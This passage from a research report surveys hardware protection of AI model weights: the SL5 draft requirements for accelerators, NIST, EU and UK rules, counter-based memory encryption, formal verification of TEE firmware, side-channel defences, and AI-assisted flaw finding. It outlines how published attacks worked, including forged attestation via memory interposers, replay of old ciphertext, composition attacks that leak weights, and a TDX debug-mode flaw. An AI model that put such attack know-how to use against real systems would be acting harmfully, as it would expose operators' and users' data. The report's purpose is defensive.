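France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reached a similar view in a technical position paper. It found a lack of mature software that combines attestation with the delivery of secrets, the key broker's job. It advises organisations to use confidential computing only when the expected benefit exceeds the development cost. CENSUS's trouble with combined attestation on Google Cloud fits this assessment.

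### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

The most detailed public requirements for AI hardware come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. It wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first preliminary draft, version 0.1. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which means it lists additions and changes to that catalogue.

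The draft, which no company has to follow, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but, according to the draft, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Its main demand is that the accelerator should defend itself. Data should arrive encrypted, and the accelerator should shut the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting them. It should encrypt the results before letting the host back in. The host should be unable to override this, whatever its privileges. Current NVIDIA GPUs meet only part of the list:

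| Draft requirement | NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself keeps the host out of its memory | This depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU |
| Hardware encrypts links between accelerators | Yes, in the multi-GPU mode, for up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection covers the compute cores and memory | NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks of this kind |
| The accelerator runs only signed code, including each operation of the model | It checks its firmware, but relies on the CPU side for the rest |
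| Approved operations cannot leak data in combination | No mechanism prevents this |

The first row matters because the TEE.fail researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation with a forged CPU report. A GPU that controlled its own isolation would not rely on the CPU in this way, though the owner would still have to send the weights to the right GPU.

The last row concerns what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. Suppose one approved operation copies numbers into a working area and another returns that area's contents to the host. They produce an answer when run in the intended order, but a compromised host might call them in a different order and receive part of the weights, even though every operation has a valid signature.

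The draft mentions two possible solutions. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence, and the CPU is not trusted. Alternatively, the developer can merge many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that the whole program leaks nothing. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the model's software harder to write.

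The draft also asks buyers to test a sample of chips from each delivery to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid evidence, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For features that do not exist yet, it urges developers to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, since adding them takes years.

### What the rest of the SL5 draft would cost

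The weights would be stored in "Weight Enclaves", which are closed sections of a network that has no outside connection. Unlike the enclaves inside a processor, these are groups of machines in one building. Hardware would limit how much data can leave each enclave. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it lets each organisation set its own limit.

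As a hypothetical example, if a developer wanted the theft of a one-terabyte model to take two years, it would have to limit outgoing data to about 16 kilobytes per second, or 4,000 tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single GPU running a small model produced more than 11,000 tokens per second. The draft therefore suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combining results before they leave. If the thief compressed the model, the limit would have to be even lower.

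Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, since the draft forbids network connections between enclaves. That ban conflicts with how companies train their largest models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables, so that the sites can work on one model almost in real time. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may become infeasible under their rules. They mention sending updates between sites once a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative.

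To guard against a technician installing an interposer during a repair, the draft requires two people to be present together in rooms that hold protected information, both vetted to the highest of five levels. The draft lists as an open question whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state from recruiting both, and says government help may be necessary.

A public chatbot could not run on a network with no outside connections, so the draft is mainly for a developer whose models do AI research internally. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate SL5 design for facilities that run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols between them. It is a research design and does not describe an existing facility.

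### From the July 2026 workshop to a standard

The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the agency held its workshop in July 2026 as part of developing them. The NIST programme includes talks on the SL5 overlay, an SL3 standard from RAND, a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, a part of NIST), and NIST's own analysis. These are at very different stages:

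| Document | Stage | Does anyone have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 overlay | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | No |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Talk at the July workshop | No |
| CAISI's framework | In development | No |
| NIST's analysis (SP 800-239) | Initial public draft, July 2026 | No; voluntary outside government |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Published, May 2026 | No, unless a law or contract requires it |

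The programme gives only the titles of RAND's SL3 standard and CAISI's framework, so it does not show what either would require of hardware. RAND's 2024 study does not include confidential computing in its list for SL3, so the new standard may not require it either.

NIST published its draft analysis on 27 July, with comments due by 25 September, according to Guo and Tomlinson's publication page. The framework for whole data centres is still in progress, although a law firm's alert about the analysis is titled *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft identifies threats and recommends measures, but does not set a security level that data centres must reach. For hardware, it recommends a root of trust and confidential computing, combined with "zero trust", the practice of checking every user, device and request even inside the network. It does not specify which components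 need attestation or whether traffic between GPUs needs encryption.

The analysis also leaves out the building, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to cover elsewhere. These are the routes by which attackers introduce interposers. One recommendation is that a human check versions and permissions and give final approval before a new model goes into service. This is relevant when an attacker has stolen the account of the person who approves software, but requiring a second approver would help more, since the attacker would then need two accounts.

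Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack established security standards. Until they exist, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where GPU connections and management networks need different ones. It also notes that, outside classified facilities, current data-centre standards rarely address emanations, the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. The SL5 draft addresses them with shielded rooms and racks.

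NIST is writing overlays for securing AI systems. It describes them as a starting point and says organisations do not have to use them.

The European standards body ETSI has got further, with a finished technical specification called *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). ETSI (2026) describes it as a systematic baseline for platforms that train and run models. This is a more modest goal than SL5, so the specification is more useful to an ordinary company but less useful against attacks by a state.

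### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to protect weights. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not specify which hardware protections count as adequate. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code lists attested trusted execution environments as one way to protect weights in use.

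EU rules for financial companies are more specific about data. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must have a policy for encrypting data in use where necessary. If it cannot encrypt the data, it must process them in a separate and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A confidential virtual machine is one way to do this, but the rules do not require one. Data protection law in the EU and the UK is broader and requires security appropriate to the risk. The Confidential Computing Consortium names DORA, the AI Act and UK data protection law as reasons organisations adopt confidential computing. That may well be true, but none of these laws makes it compulsory for AI services in general.

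France's SecNumCloud certification sets stricter rules for cloud companies. Section 19.6 covers protection against non-European laws, such as those that let a foreign court order a company to hand over data. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, judges that confidential computing alone does not meet this section, so a foreign cloud company cannot satisfy it just by encrypting customers' memory.

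Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers, including chipmakers, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reports would help the customers of a cloud company whose servers were under attack. The duty does not cover flaws that only researchers and the vendor know about, so it would not have shortened the eight months between ETH Zurich's report of Fabricked and its publication.

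The NIS2 directive requires data-centre operators in the EU to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends similar rules to large data centres. Both cover how operators manage security and leave the choice of processor to them.

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their approach to safety, including how they secure unreleased model weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that the US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing the security of the AI it buys. Companies that want Pentagon contracts will have to meet whatever requirements it sets.

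Data centres also lack a critical infrastructure designation under US policy, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). The designation would bring federal coordination but would not by itself require GPUs to encrypt their links or detect tampering, so for now developers who want those features have to ask for them when they buy the chips.

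## What research is needed as attacks adapt?

Some published attacks exploit weaknesses in the silicon, which no update can remove. Software protections can also fail once somebody studies them. *TDXploit*, for example, describes how Intel's protection against single-stepping made a more accurate attack possible. New protections therefore need testing by people who know exactly how they work and want to break them.

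### Memory encryption that repeats itself

TEE.fail works because server memory encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext, and DDRop works because the encryption has no way to detect old data. The known remedy starts with counting the writes to each address and including that count in the encryption tweak.

The toy cipher used earlier for patients' test results shows the effect. It adds a tweak to the result, applies E(x) = 37x + 11, adds the tweak again and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the tweak at address A is now 20 plus the number of writes so far:

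| Write | Result | Ciphertext with a fixed tweak | Ciphertext with a write counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71 | 09 |
| 2 | 1 | 08 | 84 |
| 3 | 0 | 71 | 85 |
| 4 | 0 | 71 | 23 |

An observer can no longer see that patients 1, 3 and 4 had the same result. If an attacker restores the first ciphertext, 09, after the fourth write, the processor decrypts it with the latest tweak and gets 78, which is not a valid result.

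Real data have no such obviously invalid values, so each line of memory also needs a check value. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) points out that check values alone do not stop replay. The counters therefore need a tree like the one in the original SGX. It would detect both dropped writes and restored data.

A rough calculation shows how much memory and bandwidth such a tree would need for 512 GB of protected memory, assuming 64-byte lines and about 2 MB of counters on the chip. The first design fits eight counters into each line, as the original SGX did, and the second fits 64 smaller ones.

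| | Eight counters per line | 64 counters per line |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used for counters | 73 GB (14%) | 8 GB (1.6%) |
| Extra traffic when reading data in order | About 14% | About 1.6% |
| Extra reads for one random access, at worst | 5 | 2 |

Small counters run out sooner, and the processor then has to re-encrypt the whole group. Writes add more overhead than the table shows because the processor must also update the counters. The check values also need space, although Intel's integrity mode already stores one in the memory used for error correction.

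An AI service might slow down less than a database because it reads model weights largely in order. The weights also stay the same while the service runs, so they could all share one version number instead of needing billions of counters. Users' conversations change constantly, so they would still need their own counters.

*YAVIN* (2026), a design for edge devices that calculate inside their memory, puts trusted circuits at both ends of the memory connection. These circuits share keys and authenticate their messages. A server built this way might need to keep only a running count for each connection, as the encrypted link between a CPU and a GPU does. But it would need new memory modules, and customers would have to trust the companies that make them.

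As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. A new design should withstand the interposers that broke the old one. It must produce different ciphertext when the same value is written twice, and the server must stop if someone restores old data or drops a write. The developers should also measure its speed with a large model running.

### What have researchers proved about the firmware?

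Better memory encryption would not help if the firmware that controls it had a flaw. Formal verification can rule out whole types of flaw, but only in what researchers verify, which is often a simplified model.

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) models AMD's technology, including SEV-SNP, in about 1,400 lines of code. Das works for AMD, but the model is based on public specifications. A program called a solver searches for ways to break each security rule. For example, to check that only a page's owner can access it, the solver searches for any other party that could. If it proves there is none, the rule holds in the model.

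The model satisfied all 14 confidentiality rules and all 7 integrity rules, and the hypervisor always regained control. The model failed the rule that a virtual machine must eventually make progress, which is consistent with AMD not promising availability.

The model deliberately leaves out the chip's low-level behaviour. The Fabricked attack misdirected writes inside the processor, and StackWarp exploited a circuit shared by two threads. Both attacks can therefore work on a real processor even though every rule holds in the model.

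According to *RealmEye* (2026), researchers have used theorem proving, model checking and tests of concurrent operations to verify the specification and a prototype of the Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines in Arm's CCA. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied another tool to the source code and found places where it did not meet the specification. They warn that a single tool can miss bugs.

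For Intel's TDX, Weerasena and colleagues cite formal work on attestation and on the life cycle of a confidential virtual machine. The next table compares these results with the proof for the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine:

| Technology | What researchers verified | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | 21 security rules in a model of the specification | The actual firmware and chip |
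| Arm CCA | The specification and a prototype of the management firmware | Production firmware and hardware |
| Intel TDX | Attestation and the virtual machine's life cycle | The complete code of the TDX module |
| AWS Nitro Isolation Engine | Code for starting, running and removing virtual machines | The compiler and the hardware |

A useful proof would have to cover flaws like the one Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*. Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module can move a running virtual machine to another server, and a malicious host could switch the virtual machine into debug mode as it arrived and then read all its memory.

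The module could pause while importing a virtual machine, but it did not record that the import had begun. During the pause, it still accepted a command meant for setting up new virtual machines. That command could turn on debug mode and then fail without undoing the change. Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that marks an import as started.

A solver can find this kind of mistake if the model allows for the host interrupting an import. If the model treats the import as a single step, the flaw cannot occur in it, so a proof about that model would not reveal it.

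Proofs also take a lot of work to write and maintain. AWS needed a very long proof for a single small program, while version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code. Each new feature may require new proofs, a good reason to leave out features that few customers need. Until the fix is fully deployed, Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is off.

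A convincing result would be a proof about the exact program whose hash appears in the attestation report. Outsiders should be able to rerun the proof on that program, and it should list all its assumptions about the hardware.

Hardware can prevent some errors without a proof. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) promotes CHERI, a British processor technology that attaches limits to each pointer, the value that tells a program where its data are. The processor blocks any access outside those limits. CHERI would probably have stopped another flaw from the same review, which exposed up to 8 kilobytes of the module's memory. It would not have stopped the debug-mode flaw, because that flaw involved no access outside the permitted memory.

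### Designs that outsiders cannot inspect

The open designs of Caliptra and OpenTitan let anyone look for mistakes in a root of trust. AI accelerators are much harder to inspect. NVIDIA published the design of a small accelerator, NVDLA, in 2017, but not the designs of its data-centre GPUs. Gu and colleagues therefore had to study the H100's confidential mode from the outside.

Publishing a whole GPU design would give away a company's most valuable secrets. A company could instead publish only the parts that enforce isolation, such as the copy engines' encryption and the filter on the GPU's registers. Outsiders would still need to test samples of finished chips, because a published design does not prove that the factory built it unchanged. A good test would be to hide flaws in a copy of the design and count how many an independent team finds.

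Chipmakers can also give selected reviewers access to closed designs. Google Project Zero (2023), a team of security researchers, describes a review based on source code that Intel had not yet released. Intel later held a review with Microsoft that ended with two weeks of joint work on site. In 2025 Google's engineers spent five months on another review with Intel's staff, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

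| Review | What the reviewers could use | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Google, published in 2023 | Pre-release source code of TDX 1.0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | Most of the TDX 1.5 code and its specifications | 6 |
| Google, published in 2026 | Updated source code, documentation and a server for live tests | 5 |

Three of the flaws Microsoft found in its review broke TDX's central guarantee by letting attackers either forge attestation data or take over the whole module. Access to the code helps reviewers find serious problems.

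But in its latest review, Google could not examine the source code of MCHECK, which checks a machine's configuration before TDX starts. Swidowski and colleagues call MCHECK undocumented, closed and complex.

Google and Microsoft are also cloud operators, and TDX is meant to protect customers from cloud operators. Both companies have good reasons to want a secure product, and their published findings are useful, but a customer who distrusts them still needs a reviewer who doesn't run a cloud.

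An independent laboratory could keep source code, circuit designs and specially unlocked chips in a secure room for researchers to examine. The researchers would agree to protect trade secrets, and the chipmaker would agree to let them publish any flaw after a fixed period. Each of their reports should list what they were not allowed to see. Researchers should also be able to build the firmware themselves and compare its hash with the one in customers' attestation reports.

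Chipmakers have little reason to accept such terms unless a large buyer demands them. The UK government plans to spend £400 million on specialised chips for a public supercomputer and says it can use its purchases to set security expectations. It could require chipmakers to give independent reviewers access as a condition of those contracts.

### Inference software that leaks less

Even with perfect firmware, the host can learn about a prompt by watching which parts of memory the software reads. The simplest protection is to read everything every time. In the earlier example with eight words in four cache lines, the tokeniser would read all four lines for each word, so the host would always see the same pattern.

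Hornetz and colleagues stored the vocabulary of the Llama 3.2 model in a data-oblivious map, a structure whose memory accesses look the same whichever entry the software retrieves. This avoids reading the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 entries for each token, which would be slow. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as with an ordinary map, but still only microseconds per token, so the model's calculations take most of the time for short prompts. Long prompts may need a faster method.

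The user's device could also convert the prompt into tokens before sending it, since many tokenisers are public. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) assume this arrangement in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* and address the next leak, which occurs when the server looks up each token's number in another table to get its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Anyone who sees which row the server reads can identify the token.

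A general solution is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which shuffles and re-encrypts data at every access, but it made these embedding lookups about 200 times slower for a 256-token prompt. Umar and colleagues found that calculating each embedding with a small neural network had less overhead. The network performs the same steps for every token and needs no table.

This made GPT-2 only 2–5% slower than with no protection, and its output quality was comparable after further training. However, GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the tests ran on CPUs. Researchers need to repeat the test on a larger model, because larger models have larger embeddings.

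AI assistants that store information about a user for later conversations create another leak, because the records they look up can reveal the topic. *Opal* (2026) keeps this memory in oblivious RAM (ORAM), which hides which records are accessed. It also keeps a protected record with a counter to detect when someone has restored an old version of the memory.

Much less is known about leaks from the intermediate results that a GPU stores during a conversation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *$91,000 in Grants* describes a project at Durham University that will examine whether timing or power use reveals a prompt's contents or length.

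Developers also need to know whether a change has helped. The open-source toolkit *SNPeek* estimates leakage on production AMD servers using statistics and machine learning. A developer could run it before and after a change, and should retrain the attack on the new version each time. Otherwise, a protection might appear to work only because the attack was trained on the old version.

### Computing without trusting a chip

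Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation protect data without relying on a trusted chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer. Multi-party computation splits each secret number among several servers so that no server can work it out alone.

For example, suppose the secret number is 6 and all results wrap around at 97. The user sends 41 to one server and 62 to another, so neither server sees the 6. The two shares add up to 103, which wraps around to 6. Each server multiplies its share by 3, giving 26 and 89 after wrapping around. The user adds these to get 115, which wraps around to 18, the correct value of 3 × 6.

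The servers can multiply a secret number by a public one without communicating. But if the model weights are secret too, each multiplication involves two secret numbers, and the servers have to exchange messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and some of its other operations are even harder to split between servers.

Umar and colleagues consider hardware protection cheaper and more practical for large applications than either method. PUMA, a multi-party system published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter model, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. In one of Asad and Grunseid's slower tests, a confidential GPU running a model of similar size produced about 106 tokens per second for each of 64 users, so an answer of the same length would take about a second.

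That is roughly a 30,000-fold difference, although the two tests used different hardware and newer multi-party systems are probably faster. Tests of homomorphic encryption have mostly used models much smaller than a modern chatbot, so it is hard to give a fair figure for a large model.

Multi-party computation fails if enough of the servers combine their shares, so different companies should run them. Homomorphic encryption can hide a prompt from the server, but hiding the weights as well requires more computation. Neither method, in its basic form, proves that the server used the right model.

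Splitting secrets is already practical for small amounts of data. A model owner could divide the key to the weights among three brokers so that releasing it requires any two of them to agree. A thief who took over one broker could not recover the key, although the complete key would still end up in a TEE. A cryptographic system could replace the TEE for a whole language model only if it gave the same answers at a price and speed that users accept.

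### When AI searches for flaws

Chipmakers may have less time to make these changes if AI helps attackers find flaws faster. There is still little public evidence of this for hardware, but the latest TDX review gives an early example for firmware.

Swidowski and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to analyse code and NotebookLM, another Google AI tool, to navigate long specifications. They also read the code themselves and ran experiments on a server. Two conventional code-analysis programs produced few findings. Because people and AI worked together, the five confirmed vulnerabilities do not show what AI could have found alone.

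AI may help less with flaws in the silicon itself. Finding StackWarp and TEE.fail required experiments on real machines, and a model cannot read a circuit design that the manufacturer keeps secret. But AI can still help researchers write tests and interpret results.

Fixing flaws takes time even when the people who find them cooperate with the vendor. Google found the TDX flaws in the second and third quarters of 2025, and Intel released updates between September and December. The two companies disclosed the flaws on 10 February 2026, and Intel began the process that lets customers confirm through attestation that a machine has the fixes only after that. In August, Intel (2026) announced updates for further high-severity flaws in the TDX module.

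At the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit, Jason Clinton of Anthropic estimated that an openly available model would have advanced autonomous hacking abilities within seven to ten months. The Confidential Computing Consortium reports that he called this a personal estimate. If he is right, attackers could run such a model on their own computers, where no AI company could monitor or block them. Seven to ten months is about how long Intel and Google took to find, fix and disclose the TDX flaws.

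Updates can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new firmware to see what changed. AI could speed up that work enough that an attack is ready before most operators have installed the fix. A flaw in the memory encryption engine is worse because it remains until the operator replaces the processor.

Chipmakers can run the same tools on their source code and circuit designs before making a chip. This gives defenders an important advantage, because outsiders usually have only the finished product. However, the tools will produce false alarms, and an expert will have to spend time checking each one.

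A fair test of an AI bug-finding tool would use code with unpublished flaws, since the model's training data may include published ones. Testers should count the flaws the tool finds, its false alarms and the hours of expert work. They should also measure how long each fix takes to reach every server, because faster discovery helps defenders only if repairs keep up.

Future chips could be easier to repair if more of their security functions were in firmware that operators can update. AMD's Milan processors show the danger of a flaw in code that nobody can change. But attackers can also target the update mechanism, so the code that checks updates has to stay small and fixed. This makes it a good candidate for formal verification.

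### Who is funding the work?

The UK government has set out one of the broadest research programmes in this field. Three bodies run it: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Their call for information in January 2026 listed eight possible research areas:

| Area | Aim |
|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Control what passes between AI systems of different trust levels |
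| Trusted computing | Attest hardware, firmware, software, weights and AI agents |
| Digital rights management | Prevent unauthorised copying of weights and confirm which weights are running |
| Verifiable confidential computing | Resist side channels and give stronger assurance |
| Advanced cryptography | Reduce the exposure of data and models |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Detect intruders and theft on fast connections |
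| Telemetry | Collect the data needed to detect and investigate attacks |
| Adversarial machine learning | Stop a model's answers from revealing secrets |

The call closed on 28 February. The government said it would use the responses to plan pilots, including tests of different approaches in a controlled environment. It also asked respondents how they would prove that their ideas work.

In its response, the Confidential Computing Consortium asked for research into a common format for attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA, which would make it easier to check a machine with parts from several companies. The consortium's discussion of advanced cryptography covered only protection against quantum computers and left out methods that could replace its members' trusted hardware.

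The UK's hardware plan followed in June with £18 million for hardware security research, including memory security. It is meant to help research results reach commercial products. CHERI, the plan's main example, protects against programming errors but does not stop an interposer, so redesigned memory encryption would need separate support.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £50 million into work that includes the Scaling Inference Lab, and the government is adding at least £20 million. The lab lets companies test new AI hardware on realistic tasks. Its stated focus is performance, but it could also test whether an accelerator's isolation withstands an attack.

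Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, argues that hardware vendors and cloud companies are developing security protocols for AI with little input from the wider security community. Egan, whose research ARIA supports, asks security experts to work on efficient attestation, secure connections between accelerators and protection for their memory. Attestation and secure connections would have to cover the software that controls NVLink routing, which customers cannot yet attest.

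The Confidential Computing Consortium's own grants are much smaller. It funded two of the 35 proposals it received, at $45,500 each. One is the Durham study of leaks from GPUs. The other is an Indiana University project to develop Deko, a system that lets people verify which inputs and privacy rules produced a dataset.
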